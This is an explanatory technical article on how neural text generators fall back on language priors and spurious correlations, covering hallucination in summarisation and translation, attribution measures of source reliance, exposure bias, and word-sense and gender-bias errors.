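# Spurious correlations and language priors in neural text generation

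## How text generators use a source, and what counts as a shortcut

Many text generators work from an input, called the source, that their output should agree with. A translation system works from a sentence in another language, a summariser from a document, a captioning system from a photograph, and a chatbot from whatever the user has typed. These systems also learn which words usually go together, and sometimes these patterns override the source, making the output fluent but wrong about what it was supposed to report.

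In an invented example, a local paper's football report reads, "Northfield led until the 88th minute, when Ashby scored twice to win 3–2." An automatic summariser turns this into "Northfield held on to beat Ashby 3–2." The summary is fluent and has the right teams and score, but it names the wrong winner. One plausible explanation is that teams leading in the 88th minute usually win, so late leads and victories went together in the summariser's training text. Other explanations fit the error about as well, and telling them apart requires some account of how these systems produce a sentence and what their training rewards.

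### One token at a time

A text generator handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a vocabulary that its developers fix in advance. In *Machine Translation*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show how Google's translation system split a headline into tokens. It broke "Jet" into "J" and "et" and "feud" into "fe" and "ud", but kept "seat" and "width" whole. Such vocabularies commonly hold 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

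The standard design for translation is the encoder-decoder model. The encoder converts the source tokens x into a numerical representation, h. The decoder uses h and the output so far to produce the next token, and repeats this step until it produces a token that marks the end. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current systems, information moves between tokens through attention, which weights some tokens more heavily than others. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, distinguish three routes for attention in the encoder-decoder: among the source tokens, among the output tokens, and from source to output. The last route, cross-attention, is the only way the source can influence what the decoder writes. If it contributes little, the decoder can still predict the next token from its own earlier output.

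A decoder-only model has no separate encoder. The source is the first part of a sequence, the output continues it, and a single attention mechanism covers both. Chatbots are built this way, and according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoders for general-purpose work. Zhang and colleagues trained both designs at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters and found comparable results after instruction tuning. They measured general task performance, however, and did not test whether a model without a dedicated channel for the source loses track of it more easily.

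Whatever the design, the model computes the probability of an output y of m tokens, given the source x, as a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the source and all the output tokens before it. The network assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In an example from *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. A decoding rule then chooses the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

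The product form explains how one bad word choice could make the whole football summary wrong. Suppose that after "Northfield" the model gives "held" a probability of 0.5 and "lost" 0.3. Once "held" is in the output, "on to beat Ashby" is the natural continuation, and the plain procedure never revises earlier words.

### What training rewards

Developers set the network's parameters by maximum likelihood. They collect sources, each with a human-written output, the reference, and adjust the parameters so that the references become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the average loss over the T tokens of a reference y*:

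loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(y*ₜ | x, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a reference token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 if the probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01.

The training loss gives every token the same weight. In a short match summary, the choice between "beat" and "lost to" determines whether the sentence is right, while most of the other tokens are names, small words and stock phrases. A model can therefore reduce its loss a good deal by becoming better at football prose in general. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) note in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that word-level likelihood does not necessarily reward summarisers for agreeing with the document. Jurafsky and Martin observe more broadly that next-word training cannot ensure that the text is true.

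Training differs from use in a second way. During training, the decoder always receives the correct preceding words from the reference, a practice called teacher forcing. It can predict many tokens from those words alone, without the source; after "scored twice in the last two", "minutes" is close to certain. When the finished system generates text, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in their *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, list this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the causes of unsupported output and note that errors can mount as the text gets longer. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) calls the same effect in newer language models error snowballing.

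Developers train most current systems in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. One of these, C4, contains 156 billion tokens. Nobody labels any of this text as a source or a reference, although it naturally includes some translations and documents with summaries. Fine-tuning continues the training with the same loss on a smaller, chosen set, such as articles with summaries or instructions with suitable responses. For chatbots, developers add a stage in which the model learns from people's preferences between two responses. The model can pick up associations between words at any of these stages.

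### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They start from all the rules a network might implement. Only some of these fit the training examples. Fewer also work on new examples from the same distribution, which is what an ordinary test set contains, and fewer still keep working when the data change in some systematic way. A shortcut works on the ordinary test set but fails on the changed data, where the intended solution still works.

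Their demonstration used a small network that sorted pictures into stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position rather than shape. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the correct answer in training, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

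A network learns a shortcut rule from a regularity in its training data. Geirhos and colleagues call this regularity a shortcut opportunity, though the more common name is a spurious correlation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an association between a label and an attribute that also occurs with other labels. The paper calls the attribute "non-predictive", which is a little loose, since the attribute may predict the label very well in the training data even though it cannot determine the label.

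Their survey also explains why ordinary training picks up such attributes. Training minimises the average loss, and a model can achieve a low loss by relying on an attribute that usually agrees with the label and is easier to learn than the feature that matters. If 95 of every 100 pictures had followed the corner pattern, a rule based on position alone would have been wrong on only five. More data of the same kind would not change that proportion, and Geirhos and colleagues warned that very large datasets still contain plenty of shortcut opportunities.

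The football summary has the same structure, with the late lead as the attribute and the victory as the label. But writing involves far more decisions than sorting pictures, and each depends on the ones before. Even if a model had an independent 99 percent chance of choosing each token acceptably, it would choose all the tokens in a 40-token text acceptably only about two times in three. In reality the choices are not independent, and one wrong word makes further wrong words more likely.

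A decoder can also write a respectable sentence when its source is blank, using only its language prior, the probability it gives each next word from the preceding output alone. The star-and-moon classifier could only guess if given a blank picture, and its accuracy would show this. Geirhos and colleagues cite captioning systems that produced plausible captions without using the image. Fluency is therefore no evidence that a system has used its source. Relying on the preceding words is not a fault in itself, since grammar requires it. They are a sound basis for choosing "minutes" after "the last two", but using them alone to choose the winner of a match is a shortcut.

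### Three ways to lose the source

The simplest failure is that the model does not use the source for some or all of its output. The summariser may have taken the names and the score from the report but generated the word "held" only from its own earlier words and the usual patterns of football prose. Maynez and colleagues describe a poorly informed decoder as functioning more like an open-ended language model. We can check this by removing or replacing the source. If the probability of the word hardly changes, the source was not contributing to it.

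When a cue misleads the model, the source does influence the output, but the model relies on the wrong part of it. The phrase "led until the 88th minute" raises the probability of "held on", and the rest of the sentence does not lower it again. Deleting the early lead from the report but keeping the result should then correct the error. The deletion would make no difference if the model were ignoring the report. Ji and colleagues describe causes of this kind. Encoders can learn wrong correlations between parts of the training data, and decoders can attend to the wrong part of the source and mix up facts about similar entities. Forcing a model to give the source more weight should help when it is ignoring the source, but may do harm when the misleading words are in the source.

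Training data can also be unfaithful. If the references regularly contain things their sources do not, training rewards the model for inventing such things. WikiBio, a dataset for generating short biographies, pairs the information box of a Wikipedia page with the page's first sentence, and Ji and colleagues report that 62 percent of those sentences contain information missing from the box. Maynez and colleagues examined XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the reference summary is the journalist's own introductory sentence. Three trained annotators checked the summaries of 500 articles, and for 76.9 percent of the human-written references, all three agreed that at least one word lacked support in the article. A summariser trained on match reports with references like these might well add an attendance figure that the report doesn't contain.

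The four summarisers in that study, all older designs, were at much the same level as the references, between 73.1 and 79.3 percent. The data do not seem to explain everything, however, because the systems misrepresented the article more often. Where the journalists' references departed from the article, they mostly added material. Only 7.4 percent of them misrepresented what was in it, compared with 16.9 to 19.9 percent of the systems' summaries. Ji and colleagues likewise cite work in which unsupported output persisted even though sources and references matched closely.

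These failures can overlap, because unfaithful training data is a cause of errors, while the other two describe what happens during generation. A model trained on references that stray from their sources may learn that the source is a poor predictor of the next word, and so ignore it.

### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

Researchers call output that the source does not support a hallucination. Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Northfield's victory is intrinsic, and an invented attendance figure would be extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues define the terms slightly differently, calling a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material in the document and extrinsic if it adds new material. The two definitions can classify the same error differently. One of their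 summarisers produced "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" from an article that named Khan as a likely candidate for mayor without stating whether he had held the office before. Maynez and colleagues count this as intrinsic, though strictly speaking the article does not contradict it.

Faithfulness is agreement with the source, and factuality is agreement with the world, so a sentence can have one without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model is asked where the games took place according to the document, and it answers "Paris, France". The answer is true but unfaithful, and *HalluLens* classes it as an intrinsic hallucination.

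Researchers disagree about whether true additions should count as errors. Maynez and colleagues would accept those that improve a summary, but over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations they found in system output were false.

Since then, the word "hallucination" has also been applied to models that answer questions without a source document, and its meaning has broadened. Bang and colleagues now define extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data, so an outdated answer that matches that data is wrong but not hallucinated. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose that every evaluation state which "world" it checks claims against and what takes precedence when sources conflict. In their example, a model receives a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that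 he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination when checked against the passage but correct when checked against the real world. The choice matters in practice because the definition shapes what a benchmark measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out. To find out whether a learned association has displaced the source, an evaluation has to check the answer against the source, because a test of factuality alone would mark the Paris answer correct.

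## The language prior: what a model would write without the source

The language prior shows, word by word, what the model would have written without the source. This helps us judge whether a word came from the source.

### Prior and evidence

Let x be the source, y a possible next word and "prefix" the output so far. The prior is an average over all the sources the model might have received:

p(y | prefix) = Σₓ p(x | prefix) × p(y | x, prefix)

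Each source is weighted by p(x | prefix), its probability given the words written so far. After "The singer was born in", biographies of singers carry nearly all the weight and football reports almost none. If biographies of London-born singers make up 30 percent of the weight, and the model always copies the birthplace correctly, the prior for "London" is 0.30.

Nobody can sum over every possible source, so researchers approximate the average. They run the system with a blank source, or they give the prefix to a separate language model that never receives a source. Neither method gives exactly the average in the formula. A translation model always had a source during training, so a blank one may make it behave oddly.

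Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures what a particular source adds to the prior:

PMI(y; x | prefix) = log [p(y | x, prefix) / p(y | prefix)]

Rearranging this gives

log p(y | x, prefix) = log p(y | prefix) + PMI(y; x | prefix)

PMI is positive for words that the source makes more probable, negative for words that it makes less probable, and zero for words whose probability it does not change. The equation follows from the definition and holds for any model, so it does not imply that the network computes two terms and adds them. Newer work applies the same identity to earlier text instead of a separate source. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to choose words during generation, and *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) uses it to decide how much each word counts in training.

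Suppose that after "The singer was born in" the prior gives London 0.30 and Oslo 0.01, and that the source, a short biography, gives Oslo as the birthplace. The final odds are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence that the model draws from the biography:

p(Oslo | x, prefix) / p(London | x, prefix) = (0.01 / 0.30) × evidence for Oslo over London

If that evidence is only 20 to 1, Oslo is only 20/30 as probable as London. If these are the only two candidates, London has a probability of 0.60 and Oslo 0.40, and greedy decoding would write "London" every time. Oslo becomes the more probable answer once the evidence is stronger than 30 to 1, and at 60 to 1 it is twice as probable.

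A human reader would treat a plain statement of someone's birthplace as much stronger evidence than 20 to 1. The model in the example gave the biography less weight, but the biography still raised the probability of Oslo from 1 in 31 to 2 in 5. So a model can respond strongly to its source and still write the word that the prior favours.

Language models also have a cruder prior, which is how common each word is. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora et al., 2026) locates this prior in the last layer of several model families, where a single direction encodes the word frequencies of the training text. The researchers could then write each prediction as these frequencies raised to a power λ, multiplied by a term for the context. The frequencies count in full at λ = 1 and have no effect at λ = 0. Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as each passage went on. It stayed high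 when the researchers shuffled the words, and it jumped when they switched to a different article halfway through. Larger models generally had lower values of λ.

That is encouraging about common words, but it is weak evidence that a model uses its source. The context here is all the preceding text, so a summariser could reach a low λ by following its own earlier words. The prior in a football summary might also favour "held on" after "Northfield", which word frequency alone would not.

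### Why training leaves the evidence weak

The same decomposition applies to the training loss on a reference word y*:

−log p(y* | x, prefix) = −log p(y* | prefix) − PMI(y*; x | prefix)

The source lowers the loss on a word by that word's PMI. If the prefix alone gives "minutes" a probability of 0.95, the loss is already about 0.05, and even perfect use of the source could lower it by no more than that. For "Oslo", with a prior of 0.01, the source could lower the loss by up to 4.6, but most words in a biography are easy to predict from the prefix, like "minutes".

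Even for birthplaces, better use of the source reduces the average loss only slightly. Suppose that London and Oslo were the only possible birthplaces, with prior odds still 30 to 1 in favor of London, and that further training strengthened the model's evidence for the correct city from 20 to 1 to 100 to 1. On an Oslo biography, the loss on the birthplace would fall from 0.92 to 0.26. On a London biography, the loss would hardly change because it is already close to zero when the prior and the source agree. Since only one biography in 31 is about a singer from Oslo, the average saving is about 0.02. Raising the probability of one routine word from 0.95 to 0.98 would reduce the loss by more.

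A model reaches the lowest possible loss by giving every word its true probability given the source, and such a model would write "Oslo", so likelihood training does not favour the wrong city. But when data and training time are limited, a model gets little training signal for learning the evidence that overrules a strong prior, because that evidence matters only in the rare cases where the two conflict.

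### Which words a summariser writes without its article

In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) measured how often a working summariser needs its source article. They tested BART, an encoder-decoder model then among the best summarisers, in four configurations. The first was the pretrained language model, before any training on summaries, with only the summary so far as input. The other three used the fine-tuned summariser with none, part or all of the article.

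For each token in the finished summaries, Xu and Durrett compared the full system's next-token probabilities with those of the two configurations that had no article. They measured distance as the sum of the absolute differences over the vocabulary, which is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for predictions with no overlap. They then plotted the two distances against each other to map the system's decisions. A distance below 0.5 counted as a match. In the two small groups where only one configuration matched, the other's distance had to be at least 1.5. The decisions on XSum, the collection of BBC articles, divided as follows.

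| Which configuration without the article matched the full system | Share of tokens | Most common kinds of word |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 17.6% | Prepositions (28.6%), articles and other determiners (21.1%) |
| Neither | 69.6% | Nouns (20.3%), verbs (15.9%) |
| Only the pretrained language model | 2.5% | Proper nouns (37.0%) |
| Only the fine-tuned summariser | 2.1% | Auxiliary verbs (31.6%), nouns (23.7%) |
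| In the gaps between these regions | About 8% | |

Half of the 17.6 percent are prepositions and determiners, which grammar or a set phrase usually determines whatever the article is about. Much of the rest completes a familiar name, such as "Nations" after "United". The prior and the full system agree on these words because the article adds no information about them, so their PMI is close to zero and the 17.6 percent should not be read as an error rate. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents, makes a similar allowance for function words, since a large contribution from the network's internal layers may be normal for them but suspicious for a proper noun.

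The agreement could do harm when it involves names. One of BART's summaries mentioned Sadiq Khan, then a candidate for mayor of London. The first name depended on the article. When Xu and Durrett masked the word "Khan" in the article, the probability of the first piece of "Sadiq" fell from 0.97 to 0.38. But once "Sadiq" was in the summary, "Khan" followed with a probability of 0.99 even without the article. That was correct, but if the article had been about a different Sadiq, the prior would have conflicted with the source. The map cannot show which one the summary would follow, because it covers only the articles that the system summarised.

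A word can depend on the source and still be unfaithful to it. In another article, the rider Charlotte Dujardin said that her horse, Valegro, would retire after the Rio Olympics. The summariser combined information from two sentences and wrote that Dujardin would retire instead.

The two small groups in the table suggest that some predictions come from a particular stage of training. Some of the words that only the fine-tuned summariser predicted came from "letters from African journalists", part of a stock opening found in 0.5 percent of XSum's training summaries. The words that only the pretrained model predicted suggest that it memorised text during pretraining.

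*TIAO* (2026) uses this comparison to train summarisers. It masks a random part of the document, leaves the summary written so far unchanged, and measures how much the log-probability of each token changes. This scores each token by how much it depends on the source, rather than placing it in a region of a map.

### Measuring the source's share inside a translator

Researchers can also measure a model's reliance on the source without removing it, by tracing a prediction back through the network. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, did this with layer-wise relevance propagation. They set the score of the most probable next token to a total of 1 and worked backwards one layer at a time, dividing each unit's amount among its inputs according to how much each input had raised its value. The total stays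 the same at every layer, so the amount that reaches the source tokens, which is the source's share, and the amount that reaches the prefix tokens add up to 1.

In their English-to-French translators, the share started at 1, since the first word has no prefix, and declined as the translation grew. Voita and colleagues expected this, because a longer prefix narrows down which source words remain to be translated and requires more attention to fluency. They also trained systems on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs and found that more data generally gave the source a larger share. This fits the arithmetic above, since cases where careful use of the source helps are rare and a small dataset contains few of them. During training, the share first fell and then rose. Perhaps the model learns the easy patterns of the target language first, but the experiment did not test this.

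*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced a second measure, ALTI+, to analyse individual predictions. At each layer, a token's new internal vector is roughly a sum of vectors from the tokens that feed into it. ALTI+ gives the most credit to the vectors closest to that sum, then multiplies the credits through the layers to trace them back to the source and the prefix. In a translator covering 100 languages, the source had a much smaller share in translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish. Ferrando and colleagues note that ALTI+ does not cover the softmax layer, which weighs the scores of individual words against each other. It can therefore show that much of the internal vector came from the biography, but not whether the biography favoured Oslo over London.

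A large share of credit for the prefix is also easy to misread. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" make an adjective much more likely, so a method that divides credit between the source and the prefix may give the prefix most of it, even though the adjective is "noir" because of the word "black". Nguyen applied a different attribution method to a language model's answers to 120 questions and found that the model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the credit, against 25 percent for the question. It would be a mistake to conclude from such figures that the question did not matter, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. To find out which source words account for "noir", an analyst should hold the prefix fixed and divide the credit among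 the source words only.

### What happens to the share during a hallucination

If a translation model falls back on the prior when it hallucinates, the source's share should drop. Voita and colleagues tested this by giving their model random French sentences as prefixes, which were fluent but unrelated to the source. The share fell sharply, even after a single random token. Ferrando and colleagues instead inserted the marker for an unknown word into the prefix. They kept the cases where a reasonable translation turned into one with almost nothing in common with the reference, and found that the source then contributed little to the output.

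In both experiments, the researchers caused the failure by tampering with the output. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) applied ALTI+ to hallucinations that arose on their own. Professional annotators had checked 3,415 German-to-English translations, picked for looking suspicious, and found 323 hallucinations. A low source share was a good sign of the worst cases, where the whole translation was unrelated to the source. A threshold set to catch 90 percent of these would be right in 67.4 percent of the cases it flagged, compared with 31.0 percent for a threshold on the translation's overall log-probability. For all hallucinations together, including repetitive and partly correct translations, the figures were 12.5 and 13.9 percent, so the source share offered no advantage.

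Part of this result did not carry over to other languages. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) annotated translations in 18 directions and found that, on average, plain log-probability detected hallucinated sentences more reliably than ALTI+, while ALTI+ was better at detecting individual hallucinated words. They also estimated PMI directly by subtracting a word's log-probability under an empty source from its normal log-probability. Between well-resourced languages, this difference identified hallucinated words better than the normal log-probability did.

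The most direct challenge comes from Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They damaged the source rather than the output, by misspelling words, capitalising some of them or adding a random token at the start. From 50,000 English sentences they obtained about 2,200 cases in which the damage turned a decent Chinese translation into an unrelated one. They used relevance propagation, as Voita and colleagues had, to measure how much the source contributed to each translation, and its share was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the normal translations. The hallucinations differed in how that share was distributed. Much of it went to a few source tokens, mostly near the beginning, and the pattern hardly changed from one output word to the next, whereas a normal translation draws on different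 source words as it goes along.

The results are compatible if the share depends on the type of failure. An unrelated prefix makes the model more likely to continue that prefix, whereas a damaged source can keep a large share without supplying useful evidence. The share measures how much of a prediction passed through the source tokens, while PMI measures how much the source changed the probability of a particular word. A translation model stuck on one source word may have a high share and still produce a sentence determined almost entirely by the prior.

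*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) reports the same static pattern in the annotated German-to-English translations. Between consecutive output tokens, the decoder's attention moved across the source by an average of 0.082 in hallucinations and 0.124 in correct translations, a difference present from the start of the sentence. However, these measures are based on attention, which Dale and colleagues had found close to useless for spotting hallucinations across the 18 directions. They also worked poorly on summaries, where accuracy was about 57 percent, against 50 for guessing. Onyshchuk and colleagues point out that a summariser can attend to the right words and still misstate them, as BART did with the horse's retirement.

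### Exposure bias as an explanation

A few wrong words can draw a translation model away from its source. One explanation is exposure bias. The decoder sees only correct prefixes in training, so it has never had to use the source to recover from a bad one.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, studied hallucination in German-to-English systems trained on medical texts. Human judges found hallucinations in 1 to 2 percent of the translations of new medical sentences, but in 33 to 35 percent of the translations of sentences from other fields, such as law, film subtitles and the Koran. A line that should have read "So hearken not to those who deny" became "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like a medicine leaflet and shares only the negative with the source.

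The researchers then compared the probabilities that the system gave to correct translations from the unfamiliar fields and to unrelated medical sentences of the same length. The correct translations were clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the unrelated sentences were about as probable word for word, so a translation that started badly would incur almost no penalty for continuing in the same way.

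To reduce exposure bias, Wang and Sennrich trained the system further with minimum risk training, in which it generates several translations and each is penalised according to how much it differs from the reference. Hallucinations outside the medical field fell from 35 to 29 percent in one version of the system and from 33 to 26 percent in another. Voita and colleagues later found that this training also raised the source's share, especially after a random prefix. Replacing a tenth of the words on the output side during ordinary training had a similar but smaller effect.

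Exposure bias therefore seems to contribute, but most of the hallucinations remained after the treatment. The same systems rarely hallucinated on medical sentences, even though training had exposed them to no more of their own mistakes on those sentences than on others, so an unfamiliar source must also play a part. Voita and colleagues found that, in ordinary translation, the source had a larger share of the influence on the model's predictions when the model continued its own words than when it continued the reference, perhaps because its own sentences were simpler. Wang and Sennrich also acknowledge Wu and colleagues' (2018) argument that researchers have overstated how far early errors cause later ones.

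A more basic limit is that exposure bias can only explain errors that follow an earlier error. "The singer was born in" is a correct prefix, yet the model can still wrongly continue it with "London". The static attention that Onyshchuk and colleagues observed also appeared from the first step, before the decoder had made any mistakes.

Recent language models have no separate encoder, but their own output may likewise draw them away from the source as it gets longer. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) split models' summaries into individual facts and scored how well the source supported each one. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped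 in the middle but recovered by the end, so the decline is not simply a feature of summaries. Llama also gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one. The similarly sized Mistral 7B spread its attention evenly across the three, and in most cases its scores declined little or not at all. This contrast is consistent with the model's own words gaining influence as the summary grows, but it is only a correlation, and it again relies on attention as a measure of influence.

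## Misleading words in the source: the evidence from translation

A source text can make the wrong word more probable in the output. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (Emelin, Titov and Sennrich, 2020) gives the example "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988", which Google Translate rendered in German as "John traf seine Frau in der heißen Quelle von 1988". "Quelle" means a spring of water, while the season is "Frühling". Without "hot", the system translated the sentence correctly.

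The system was clearly using the English sentence, unlike systems whose output becomes unrelated to the source after training on badly matched sentence pairs. But it gave too much weight to "hot" and too little to "of 1988", which settles the meaning for a human reader. A plausible reason is that "hot" and "spring" mostly occur together in training sentences where the German has "Quelle". Emelin and colleagues tested whether such co-occurrence counts predict translation errors in general.

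### Scoring a sentence for misleading words

The researchers collected about a hundred English homographs, words with one spelling and several unrelated meanings, such as "bat", "letter" and "spring". They used the multilingual dictionary BabelNet to group each homograph's possible German translations by meaning into sense clusters, then corrected the clusters by hand. "Spring" has three clusters, for the season, the water source and the metal coil. A translation counts as wrong only if its word for the homograph comes from a different cluster than the word in the reference translation, so a synonym of the reference word is acceptable.

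Any word that appears alongside a homograph in the training data is an attractor towards the meaning that the homograph has there. In film subtitles, "summer" and "winter" were among the most frequent attractors towards the season, and "hot" and "water" towards the water source. The simplest measure of an attractor's strength is the number of times it occurs with a given meaning. The second measure is positive PMI, which compares how often a word w and a meaning s occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

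PPMI(w, s) = max(log [p(w, s) / (p(w) × p(s))], 0)

The formula printed in the paper lacks the logarithm. This must be a mistake, because a ratio of probabilities is never negative, so taking its maximum with zero would have no effect. The probabilities here are frequencies in the training data, whereas the PMI between a source word and an output word uses a model's predictions.

Suppose that "spring" means a water source in 20 percent of all its uses but in 80 percent of those near "hot". The ratio is 4, and the PPMI is log 4, or about 1.4. If "spring" means the season in 60 percent of all its uses but in only 15 percent of those near "hot", the ratio is 0.25 and its logarithm is negative, so the PPMI is zero.

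To score a sentence, Emelin and colleagues averaged how strongly all its words are associated with each meaning of the ambiguous word. They then subtracted the correct meaning's score from that of the highest-scoring wrong meaning. A large difference, which they call disambiguation bias towards the wrong meaning, indicates that the surrounding words usually occur with a meaning other than the correct one.

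### What the scores predict

The researchers trained English-to-German systems of three designs: a transformer, and the older recurrent and convolutional networks. They trained each design once on 15 million pairs of film subtitles and once on 4.9 million pairs from news and similar texts. For each of the six resulting systems, they compared every held-out sentence whose homograph was mistranslated with every one whose homograph was translated correctly. The rank-biserial correlation is the share of these comparisons in which the mistranslated sentence has the higher score, minus the share in which it has the lower one. For the count-based difference, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.73, so the mistranslated sentence scored higher in about 85 percent of comparisons. Sentence length made practically no difference.

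A lack of support for the correct meaning predicted errors better than strong support for a wrong one. When support was measured by counts, its correlation with errors was −0.47 to −0.66 for the correct meaning and 0.33 to 0.42 for the wrong one. The sentence about John's wife probably has both problems. "Hot" favours the water source, and any particular year probably appears too rarely next to "spring" to give the season much support.

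The team then picked the 3,000 sentences with the highest difference scores from each of the two collections. Error rates were up to 6.1 times as high on these as on randomly chosen sentences. The transformer, the best of the three designs, got up to 96 percent of the homographs right in the random sentences and 77 to 82 percent in the sentences chosen for their misleading words.

Part of this effect may have little to do with the surrounding words. If one meaning is much more common, almost every word, including "the", will have occurred more often with that meaning. The count-based score will then be high whenever the correct meaning is rare, and a system that simply preferred common meanings would fail on the same sentences. When Emelin and colleagues selected 3,000 sentences for the rarity of the correct meaning alone, 72.6 percent of them were also in the high-scoring set for subtitles,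 and 64.4 percent were in the high-scoring set for news.

The PPMI scores offer some evidence that the neighbouring words also matter. PPMI divides by the frequency of the meaning, yet the difference in PPMI still correlated with errors at 0.63 to 0.71. Dividing only partly corrects for frequency, since a rare meaning also has fewer known attractors. A cleaner test would change the neighbouring words and keep the meaning the same.

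### Adding one adjective

Emelin and colleagues ran such a test by adding or replacing one adjective in a sentence to draw the translation model towards a wrong meaning of a noun. They used only adjectives that the training text had already paired with the noun in its correct meaning, so "huge" could describe a baseball bat but "flying" could not. They also discarded changes that made the English much less probable according to the language model GPT-2.

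In one sentence, musicians "worked out all the bugs" in their songs, and the transformer correctly translated "bugs" as "Fehler", meaning errors. When "nasty" was added before "bugs", it chose "Käfer", meaning beetles. In another sentence, a driver opened the boot of a car to take out some flowers. Adding "large" before "boot" changed the translation to "Stiefel", the kind worn on the foot. Neither adjective would change how a human reader understood the noun.

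In sets of 10,000 altered sentences chosen for their strong attractors, the adjective turned a correct translation into the predicted wrong one in 4.6 to 24.4 percent of cases, up to 4.25 times the rate for randomly chosen alterations. Adjectives next to the homograph caused this error more often than those elsewhere in the sentence. A correlated word can therefore cause an error by itself, though it usually doesn't.

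Two bilingual judges checked whether the altered sentences had become ambiguous. They picked the wrong meaning in 11.2 percent of the altered sentences and in 11.5 percent of unaltered sentences that were already difficult. The adjectives do not seem to have confused people, but the judges' 11 percent error rate is large compared with the lower success rates. Mistakes in the reference translations also occasionally produced odd alterations, such as "vampire" before "bat" in sentences about a baseball bat.

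The systems mostly failed on different sentences. Of the alterations that caused errors in at least one of two designs trained on the same data, only 5.7 to 18.2 percent caused errors in both. Even for two transformers that differed only in their random starting values, the overlap was just 12.4 percent for news and 25.2 percent for subtitles. Because the co-occurrence counts were identical for both transformers, the counts can be used to identify sentences at risk but not to determine which ones a particular system will get wrong.

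Findings on newer language models are mixed. *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026) reports significant improvements in recognising rare meanings. *Enhancing Large Language Models' Machine Translation via Dynamic Focus Anchoring* (2025) describes language-model translators as brittle when a word has several meanings. In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) found that in translations by DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and the open model EuroLLM, the adjective "stable" before an occupation often came out as something to do with horses. In one Greek translation, a dietitian works for a stable. The occupation itself may be the attractor, since "stable" before a kind of worker usually refers to the building, as in "stable hand".

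### A pronoun against a stereotype

Gender is a cleaner test because a pronoun can determine the correct translation while the occupation suggests a different one. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives the example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation needs the feminine "la doctora", but a system that follows the stereotype writes "el doctor".

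The WinoMT test set contains 3,888 English sentences of this kind, with nearly equal numbers of men and women. It is also balanced between people whose gender is the more common one in their occupation, according to US labour statistics, and people whose gender is the less common one. A program finds the translation of the occupation and identifies its grammatical gender, so the test needs no reference translations.

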